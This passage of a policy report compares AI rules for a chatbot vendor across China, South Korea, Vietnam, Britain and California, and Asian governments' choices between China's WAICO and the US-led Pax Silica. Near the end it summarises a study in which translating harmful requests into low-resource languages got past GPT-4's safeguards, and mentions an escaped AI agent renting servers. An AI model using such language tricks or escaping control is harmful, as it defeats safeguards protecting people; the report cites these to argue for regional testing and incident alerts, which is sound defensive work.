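| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, promulgated in January 2026 | It sets principles for government and contains no penalties for companies |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Voluntary, but separate rules in force since February 2026 require labels on synthetic media |
| Malaysia | National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, 2024 | Voluntary; the government planned to introduce an AI bill in 2026 |
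| Indonesia | Circular on AI ethics, 2023 | Guidance; presidential regulations were in preparation at the start of 2026 |
| Hong Kong | Privacy commissioner's model framework, 2024, and a government guideline on generative AI, 2025 | Voluntary; the mainland's filing rules do not apply |
| ASEAN, the group of South-East Asian states | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, 2024, expanded for generative AI in 2025 | Voluntary for governments and companies |

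Most of these markets are closest to Britain in relying on general principles and existing law. India's labelling rules are more like China's. Malaysia and Indonesia are the most likely to replace guidance with binding rules, so a company planning for 2027 should check those two first.

### One assistant in five markets

Suppose the Singapore company has annual revenue of US$20 million, nearly all from an assistant it sells to online shops under its own name. The assistant gives text answers to customers' questions about deliveries and returns, arranges small refunds, and passes difficult cases to a person. It does not make images or decide whether anyone gets credit.

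| Market | Before launch | Once the assistant is running | What does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Ask the internet regulator's local office whether to file or register | Label AI output, keep out banned content and handle complaints | The companion rules, which exclude customer service |
| Seoul | Prepare a notice in Korean and appoint a local representative | Keep the notice visible | The duties for very powerful models and high-impact uses |
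| Hanoi | Classify the assistant, prepare a file and probably notify the ministry | Report serious incidents | The assessment and local contact for high-risk systems |
| London | Nothing specific to AI | Obey data protection and consumer law | Any filing or approval |
| California | Disclose that the assistant is a bot | Keep the disclosure, and publish a summary of training data if the company has fine-tuned the model | The duties for frontier developers |

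Serving Shanghai takes the most work. The company has a good argument that an assistant that discusses only parcels cannot sway public opinion, but the argument weakens if customers can get it to discuss the news. If the company accesses a model that has already completed filing through the developer's interface, the shorter registration will probably be enough. If it modifies an open-weight model and runs it itself, it may have to complete a full filing, including all the test questions. In practice, the company would also need a mainland company or partner to deal with the regulator.

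In South Korea, the company is far too small for the frontier rules to apply, but its AI revenue is about three times the threshold for appointing a local representative. The International Trade Administration's description of the threshold does not limit it to sales in South Korea, so a business with a few dozen Korean customers could need a representative.

Under Vietnam's rules, the assistant may be medium-risk. This group covers systems that could confuse, influence or manipulate users because they don't realise they are dealing with AI. Atsumi & Sakai suggest looking at features such as impersonation, direct contact with users and services offered directly to the public. The assistant talks directly to the public. The company could argue that it confuses nobody because it tells users it is an AI, but a self-declaration is probably less trouble than an argument with an inspector, so the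 company should notify the ministry. If the company sold the assistant to a Vietnamese bank and let it approve large transfers without human review, the assistant would be on the high-risk list.

The UK and California require less. British data protection law applies to the shop and its supplier, and British consumer law covers misleading answers about refunds. California prohibits hiding that customers are talking to a bot in order to persuade them to buy something, but a clear notice is enough to comply.

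### A Chinese or an American model

| | Chinese open-weight model | American hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Available, subject to filing or registration | OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there |
| The other four markets | Available, though some customers may object | Available on the supplier's terms |
| Where the chats go | To servers the company chooses | To the supplier's servers, in the regions it offers |
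| Safeguards | The company must add its own screening and monitoring | The supplier provides some of them |
| If the supplier changes its policy | The company keeps its copy | The supplier can change or withdraw the model |

Using Chinese weights does not send customers' data to China. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended over how it handled personal data. The same model running on a server in Seoul would send nothing to DeepSeek unless somebody set it up to do so. A government office or bank may still refuse a Chinese model, so the company should ask such customers before it builds anything.

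The American model takes less work to run outside China because its developer screens dangerous requests and maintains the servers. This is a modest advantage for a shop's AI assistant, but what the assistant is allowed to do matters more. The company can limit that itself, for instance by capping refunds and allowing access only to the order database.

### Duties that stay with the developer

Buying access to a frontier model does not make the company subject to the frontier rules in California, New York or South Korea. In Vietnam, the duty to classify applies to AI systems, not to models, unless a model is part of a particular system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. The company must therefore classify its assistant, but the model's developer need not classify the model.

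A company that fine-tunes a model can take on legal duties for it. Vietnam's definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a model and controls how the fine-tuning is done. California's law on training data also applies to companies that retrain or fine-tune a model they offer to the public. A business that wants to remain only a customer can often get the behaviour it needs by giving the model written instructions and documents such as its returns policy, without retraining it.

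The company will still need facts that only the developer has, such as the kind of data the model was trained on. Vietnam's decree sensibly allows for this. Tilleke & Gibbins report that a provider has to disclose only information that it lawfully controls and can lawfully access, and generally does not have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data.

### What one piece of work can cover

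A company would meet most of the disclosure duties in all five markets by telling customers at the start of each chat, in their own language, that the assistant is AI and how to reach a person. China requires more, because its labelling rules cover generated text as well as images and sound.

One technical file can serve several regulators too. It would describe what the assistant is for, what data it uses, what tests it has passed, and who can switch it off. Vietnam recognises equivalent international documentation, and lets a company use its existing assessment under the data protection law to replace the AI file or form part of it. Britain's data regulator may ask for a similar assessment, so the company should write one in English and translate it.

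Reporting procedures are harder to combine. Vietnam requires a first report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and within five working days for other serious incidents, with a follow-up within 15 days. Britain allows 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, so a procedure built around 72 hours would work in both countries. It would be too slow in China, where a company that runs a network must report a relatively serious cyber incident within four hours. The Shanghai office needs its own contact who can send a report without waiting for head office to open.

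### Where the rules conflict

Even a shop's AI assistant can run into political content. In January 2018 the Shanghai authorities made Marriott shut its Chinese website and app for a week after a customer questionnaire listed Taiwan, Tibet, Hong Kong and Macau as countries. A shop's delivery menu could cause the same problem today. If the company removed "Taiwan" from the list of countries in every market, customers in Taipei would have good reason to complain. The company can tell the assistant to decline political discussion everywhere, but it cannot avoid place names, so it needs a separate address list and separate tests for Shanghai.

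The company would also like to collect all its chat records in Singapore to find out where the assistant goes wrong, but China, Vietnam and Britain set conditions on sending personal data abroad. China exempts a company from its main transfer procedures if it transfers ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year. Between 100,000 and 1 million people, the company needs a standard contract or certification, and above 1 million it needs a government security assessment. The limits for sensitive data, such as health or bank details, are much lower. Vietnam usually requires an assessment of the transfer, and Britain requires safeguards in the contract when a London shop sends its customers' data to Singapore.

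Keeping all records in one database also complicates inspections. Vietnamese inspectors can demand system logs and training data after a violation or an accident. If British and Korean chats are in the same database, the company might have to separate them in a hurry or risk breaking another country's privacy law. The company can avoid most of these problems by keeping each market's chats in that market and sending only summary figures to Singapore, such as the share of refunds that went wrong. However, engineers in Singapore would then see fewer real conversations.

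The company has the least flexibility over access to American models. It cannot use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for Shanghai by routing the traffic through Singapore, because the suppliers' terms forbid it. Doing so would also send Chinese customers' data abroad and offer the mainland public a model that has not completed China's filing process. If it were caught, the company could also lose access to the American model in its other four markets.

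### Four ways to manage the differences

Applying one strict standard everywhere is the easiest approach to explain to staff. It works for notices, human oversight and record-keeping, because a company loses little by giving users in London the protections that Vietnam requires. It does not work for political content, because a Californian would gain nothing from an assistant that follows Chinese rules on what to call Taiwan. It also does not work for the choice of model, because no assistant in Shanghai could use an American hosted model.

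The company needs only two versions of its product to meet the rules in all five markets, whereas a separate version for each would mean testing five products after every update. One version can run in mainland China on a filed Chinese model, with its own servers and content tests. The other can serve the remaining four markets, with different notices and data settings for each, and could use a Chinese or non-Chinese model. Using the same Chinese model for both versions would reduce the engineering work but might lose cautious customers in London and California.

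International standards help mostly with paperwork. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. The certificate does not show that a particular chatbot gives safe answers, and it does not replace filing in Shanghai or notification in Hanoi. It may still save time when a large customer sends a questionnaire about AI.

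Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues that countries should base their rules on international standards because differing national rules discourage investment, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026). AWS has an interest in common standards, since it sells in nearly every market and holds this certificate itself. Small exporters would gain too, perhaps more than AWS, because they cannot afford a legal team in each country.

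Published mappings show which parts of one framework correspond to parts of another, so a company that has done the work for one can see what is left to do for the other. The United States and Singapore mapped AI Verify onto the American AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and the United States and Japan compared that framework with Japan's business guidelines in 2024. These mappings connect voluntary frameworks and do not oblige any regulator to accept another country's paperwork. A mapping between Vietnam's risk file and the records South Korea expects for high-impact AI would be more useful to exporters, because binding laws require both.

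### What compliance costs

Reliable figures for compliance costs are scarce, and many published prices for ISO/IEC 42001 come from firms that sell certification or advice. The European Commission made one of the more careful estimates in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. It expected compliance for a high-risk system worth about €170,000 to cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These forecasts assumed European wages, and the law changed before it passed, so they give at best a rough idea of what compliance might cost for a high-risk system under Vietnam's similar law. The shop assistant should cost less to make compliant because it is not high-risk.

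The possible fines are a better guide to where the company should start. It should decide where it will store its chats before it spends much on AI certificates. A missing notice in South Korea could cost it about US$21,000 once the grace period ends, while breaking Vietnam's rules on sending personal data abroad could cost 5% of the previous year's revenue or 3 billion dong (about US$115,000), according to Tilleke & Gibbins. For a company with revenue of US$20 million, 5% is US$1 million. Vietnam has also had detailed penalties for breaches of data protection and cybersecurity law since 19 August (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree*, 2026).

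## The choices facing Asian governments

Unlike a company, which can build a separate product for mainland China, a government has to deal with China and the United States at the same time. It can join China's institutions, align with the United States on chips and technology, or keep ties with both while writing its own rules. Few Asian governments have followed any of these policies completely. Their most demanding commitments are about trade and chips rather than AI safety.

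The nearest American counterpart to WAICO is Pax Silica, the US-led group on chip and AI supply chains. Its founding declaration is non-binding and had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. The table uses the July list of Pax Silica members in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026). Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement about two weeks after 29 other countries signed it on 16 July, according to Fudan University.

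| Government | Signed the WAICO agreement | In Pax Silica, July 2026 | Other relevant ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore | No | Yes | Founding members of the network of AI safety institutes |
| India | No | Yes | Belongs to BRICS with China |
| Philippines | No | Yes | US treaty ally |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Borders both China and Russia |
| Indonesia | Yes | No, but in talks | US trade agreement signed in February 2026 |
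| Malaysia | Yes | No | US trade agreement signed in October 2025 |
| Vietnam | Yes, at the end of July | No | Has its own binding AI law |
| Laos | Yes | No | Joint AI centre with a Chinese region |
| Pakistan | Yes | No | Buys most of its imported weapons from China |
| Thailand | No | No | Its prime minister spoke at the 2026 Shanghai conference |

### Joining China's institutions

Laos has one of the clearest reasons to join WAICO. It has few AI specialists and little computing power, so a training course is more useful to it than a licence to buy the latest American chips. In February 2025 it agreed to set up an AI centre with the Chinese region of Guangxi, the first such platform between China and a South-East Asian country (The Star, *China, Laos to jointly build AI innovation cooperation centre*, 2025). Laos would have one vote in WAICO, the same as China. Pakistan can make a similar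 calculation, since it already depends on China for much of its defence.

Low-cost Chinese models add to China's appeal. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that new Chinese models made up about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said companies are also turning to Chinese models where American ones are too expensive or hard to get.

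But a country does not have to join WAICO to use these models. Singapore has not signed the agreement, yet its national AI programme built a version of its South-East Asian language model, SEA-LION, on Alibaba's Qwen. The same participants thought China had done more to build other countries' skills by releasing models than by making diplomatic promises. Membership adds training places, contacts and a vote, which are worth having but much less valuable than the models.

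Others may also see members as customers. Starr reports that Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said Moscow hoped to use WAICO to promote Russian AI abroad. A small country could benefit from Chinese and Russian suppliers competing for its business, provided it has someone who can judge what they are selling.

### Aligning with the United States

Japan, South Korea and Singapore have more to gain from the American side. They want the best chips for their data centres, and their companies sell memory chips, materials or machinery to the industry that makes those chips. Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence, so it would be difficult to separate technology from the rest of the relationship.

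The United States attaches conditions to this access. Under its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, data centres in four more South-East Asian countries may need American permission to expand. Chinese companies have trained models in the region's data centres, as Asia Times notes, so some operators will lose business.

The US government also promotes packages of American AI. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of companies can offer a foreign buyer chips, cloud services, models, security and applications together, and federal lenders may help. The sellers must comply with American export controls and rules on who may use the technology. A government could get a working system much sooner this way than by building one, but it could not freely rent spare capacity to a Chinese company.

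Buying Chinese hardware instead carries a legal risk. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, even outside the United States. About a week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using 3,000 of Huawei's AI processors, then withdrew the remarks the next day. The government did not explain the reversal, so the warning may not have been the cause, but other governments could easily conclude that it was.

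Aligning with the United States doesn't guarantee access to its AI models, either. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Several participants in the discussion could not see what the group offered, since it had published no framework or roadmap. Its first funding notice listed three expected awards of US$1 million to US$50 million each, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Even if all three were for the maximum amount, the total of US$150 million would pay for only a small part of one large AI data centre.

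India shows that a country can join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, without following American policy on everything. It belongs to BRICS, hosted its own AI summit and favours voluntary AI guidelines at home. Its membership of Pax Silica is evidence of its position on supply chains, but only weak evidence of how it would vote on AI safety at the UN.

### The technology clauses in Malaysia's trade agreement

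Malaysia accepted much firmer duties in the trade agreement it signed with the United States on 26 October 2025 than Pax Silica members did by endorsing that group's declaration. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also stop its companies from "backfilling", which means selling restricted buyers what American companies may not sell them.

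Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports of a third country's goods or services for economic or national security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. Malaysia's measure must aim to address a "shared" concern.

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, told the public that Article 5.1 preserves the country's neutrality and does not bind it to follow American sanctions. It said that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation, subject to Malaysian law. The ministry's argument about Article 5.1 is reasonable, because Malaysia could deny that it shares a particular American concern. But the ministry understates Article 5.2, which requires Malaysia to align with American controls, although Malaysian law determines how.

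The American government also used softer language in public. The US Trade Representative's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, describes the two countries as "cooperating on export controls". Someone who read only the two governments' explanations would underestimate what Malaysia had signed.

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export or transit of advanced AI chips of American origin. It has a strong commercial reason to keep Washington's confidence, because it is the world's fourth-largest net exporter of AI-related hardware, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Starr cites.

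The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Either can then withdraw with 180 days' notice. Cambodia, another founding member of WAICO, signed a trade agreement with the United States on the same day as Malaysia, so even governments close to Beijing have accepted American terms.

### Whether membership of one camp excludes the other

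No published rule stops a country from belonging to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Pax Silica's declaration creates no legal duties, and WAICO's agreement places no known limits on members' other partnerships. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president then went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership in setting up the new organisation, Xinhua reported.

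The American trade agreements contain something closer to an exclusion clause. Article 5.3 of both the Malaysian and Indonesian agreements allows the United States to withdraw if its partner makes a new free trade deal, or a deal granting economic preferences, with a country that endangers essential American interests. The United States must consult first, and may then reimpose the tariffs it announced in April 2025 of 24% for Malaysia and 32% for Indonesia.

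Signing the WAICO agreement almost certainly does not trigger the clause. WAICO gives no member a lower tariff or better access to another's market, so it is hard to call it a trade or preferential economic agreement. The tariff threat has also weakened, because the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law behind those tariffs did not authorise them. But Trump has since imposed tariffs under other laws and could look for a way to do so again.

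Washington can also apply pressure without using that clause. Both trade agreements let it consider a country's cooperation on security when it decides on export controls. US officials could therefore treat a licence application for a Malaysian data centre less favourably because of Malaysia's dealings with China, without claiming that Malaysia had broken a promise. Belonging to both camps is legally safe, but it may delay a government's access to chips.

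### Indonesia's obligations to both sides

Indonesia signed its trade agreement with the United States on 19 February 2026 and the WAICO agreement on 16 July. Its chief economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said after the second signing that WAICO and Pax Silica were "not necessarily at odds", according to Antara News' *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026). He called AI a neutral tool. He also said that Indonesia had to be directly involved in global AI governance so that developing countries shared the benefits, according to a separate Antara News report.

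To test the minister's claim, the table compares the obligations Indonesia would have under each agreement once both were in force. It uses the text of the trade agreement in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026).

| If Indonesia wanted to... | WAICO agreement | US trade agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Send officials to China for AI training | In line with its aims | No restriction |
| Run a downloaded Chinese model on a ministry's own servers | In line with its aims | No clear restriction |
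| Let its companies buy services from Z.ai, which is on a US trade blacklist | No known duty either way | Must cooperate with the United States towards restricting such deals, within Indonesian law |
| Let a local data centre rent American chips to a Chinese company | No known right to do so | Must align with US export controls |
| Make every AI developer hand over its source code before launch | No known duty either way | Cannot demand this of American companies |
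| Sign a digital trade agreement with China | Not required | Must contact the United States first if the deal "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" |
| Leave the agreement | At least a year's notice | 30 days' notice |

Airlangga is right that the two commitments are compatible, but mainly because WAICO requires so little. Nearly all the limits on Indonesia's choices come from the American trade agreement. The agreement's blacklist clause goes further than the blacklist itself, which mainly stops people from supplying American technology to the listed companies. Under the clause, Indonesia is to work towards restricting its citizens' transactions with those companies more generally.

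Under an annex to the trade agreement, Indonesia is to use only communications technology suppliers that do not compromise security and intellectual property, according to The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026). Huawei is an obvious target. Washington might also try to apply the clause to Chinese AI developers it accuses of copying American models, although a company that publishes a chatbot's weights is not clearly a communications supplier.

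Under the source code clause, Indonesia could still require every AI developer to pass a safety test, as long as it treated American companies equally. It could not make access to American companies' code a general condition of entering the market, though a regulator may demand code for a specific investigation. This rules out one intrusive form of pre-release inspection but leaves plenty of room for testing how a model behaves.

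Indonesia's government describes the agreement more narrowly. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* quotes an official who called it "purely related to trade" because the United States had dropped articles on nuclear reactors, the South China Sea and border security. Those concessions matter, but the agreement still has an "Economic and National Security" section with obligations on export controls, sanctions and investment screening.

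None of these American terms was in force by early December. The agreement takes effect 90 days after both sides confirm they have completed their legal procedures, unless they set another date. Indonesia still has to consult its parliament, and its government hopes to finalise a tariff deal in December or January, according to Antara News' *Indonesia eyes US reciprocal tariff deal by December or January* (2026). With the standard 90-day wait, the duties could not begin before March 2027.

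Signing has not protected Indonesia from new tariffs, either. In July 2026 the United States imposed a 10% duty linked to forced labour, and Indonesia went back to ask for better terms (Juwita 2026, *Indonesia seeks better US tariff terms after 10% forced-labor duty*). The agreement explicitly allows the United States to add tariffs. The law firm DFDL advises businesses to treat the deal as "live but contested" (*US Indonesia Trade Deal*). For the moment, keeping ties with both sides has few drawbacks for Indonesia, and it would gain less from committing fully to either than that side's supporters might expect.

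That could change if WAICO began to set technical standards. Indonesia has promised to admit, without further checks, American goods that meet American or international standards. If WAICO members agreed on a special safety test for AI devices, Indonesia could not require it for American devices that already met those standards. A chatbot sold over the internet is probably a service, so the promise might not cover it.

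### What ASEAN could do together

The case for a third policy is that both powers want South-East Asian customers, which gives the region some bargaining power if its governments ask for the same things. In a commentary on ASEAN, the Cambodian university CamTech (2025) recommended engaging selectively with WAICO while maintaining dialogue with Western institutions, to avoid relying too much on either. ASEAN decides by consensus and its members have different partners, so it is more likely to agree on testing than on a common position towards China.

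ASEAN has begun to organise regional work on AI safety. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, chairs a regional working group on AI whose remit includes safety and standards (IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*). Malaysia has championed an ASEAN AI Safety Network with partners from outside the region, and plans to host its permanent secretariat (MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*). Neither body is publicly known to have the power to make a developer submit a model.

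#### Joint testing

The region could start by testing open-weight models in its own languages. Developers test mostly in English or Chinese, and safeguards that work in one language can fail in another. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could choose among several of these languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but the result is a good reason to test new models in Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

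Asian experts can test the same AI models together even when their governments disagree about who should lead on AI. In late 2024, Singapore ran an exercise in which specialists from nine Asian countries, including China, Japan, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, looked for cultural bias in four language models. Bias is, however, a much less sensitive subject than hacking or biological weapons.

Tanner and colleagues report that CAICT, the Chinese research institute that tests models, launched an initiative in July 2026 for organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation work. ASEAN laboratories could join it while also comparing methods with the mostly Western network that Singapore belongs to. If both groups got the same result for the same model, other governments would find that result easier to believe.

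#### Recognising each other's assessments

Mutual recognition means that countries accept each other's tests instead of repeating them. ASEAN already has such an arrangement for inspections of medicine factories. Singapore also has arrangements with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise each other's cybersecurity labels for consumer devices.

A laboratory in Singapore might test a hospital's AI diagnostic system, and Vietnam might accept the report as part of its own assessment. The two governments would first have to agree on what the test should cover and how often to repeat it, because an AI system can change with every update. They would also have to decide who is responsible if the laboratory misses a fault. Vietnam could still refuse the system for local reasons, such as poor performance on Vietnamese patients.

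A full regional agreement would take years, since most ASEAN members have no compulsory assessment for others to recognise. Two or three governments could begin with a common test report and let others join. Malaysia would be well placed to join early if it passes its planned AI law.

#### A share in incident alerts

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out the countries an attack might pass through. South-East Asian governments have a good argument for joining it, because many of the servers that an escaped AI agent could rent are in their territory. Singapore's authorities can order a local hosting company to shut down a server far more easily than American or Chinese officials can.

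Asian governments can be useful without joining the talks between the two powers. They could ask for a simple promise that whichever government first learns of an attack will also warn any country hosting it. ASEAN's regional centre for cyber emergency teams, which opened in Singapore in 2024, could pass these warnings on.

Washington and Beijing may worry that the more governments receive an alert, the sooner it will leak. Sending it only to affected countries would reduce that risk. If the two powers still refused to share alerts, ASEAN members could agree to warn each other, though they would have to detect the attack themselves. They should use an existing definition of an incident rather than write their own. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion in which participants warned that different reporting methods could make incidents hard to compare across countries.

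### Whether small states have the capacity

The main objection is that most of these countries cannot test frontier models. CamTech notes that Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia are still working on basic digital infrastructure and skills. Testing a model for biological or hacking abilities requires rare specialists, expensive computing and, for closed models, the developer's permission. Even Britain's institute, which has all three to some extent, cannot insist on seeing a new model. A regional network could easily end up only holding more meetings and producing voluntary guides.

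Countries do not each need a complete laboratory. Singapore could run the technical tests, while Laos and Cambodia supplied native speakers to write the questions and judge the answers. A laboratory in London or Shanghai is unlikely to write and judge them as well. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, and governments with little money are most likely to use such models.

This answer works for language, bias and ordinary reliability, but not for the most dangerous abilities, for which the region would still depend on institutes in Britain, China, Japan and the United States. The region's own specialists could at least read those institutes' reports critically, which is difficult for a government that has never run a test.

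Governments would also need a way to act on test results. ASEAN governments cannot stop an American or Chinese company from releasing a model, but they buy AI for their own ministries, schools and hospitals. The source code clauses in the American agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia exempt government purchases. Both countries could therefore require any supplier, Chinese or American, to pass a regional test and open its code to inspectors before winning a public contract.
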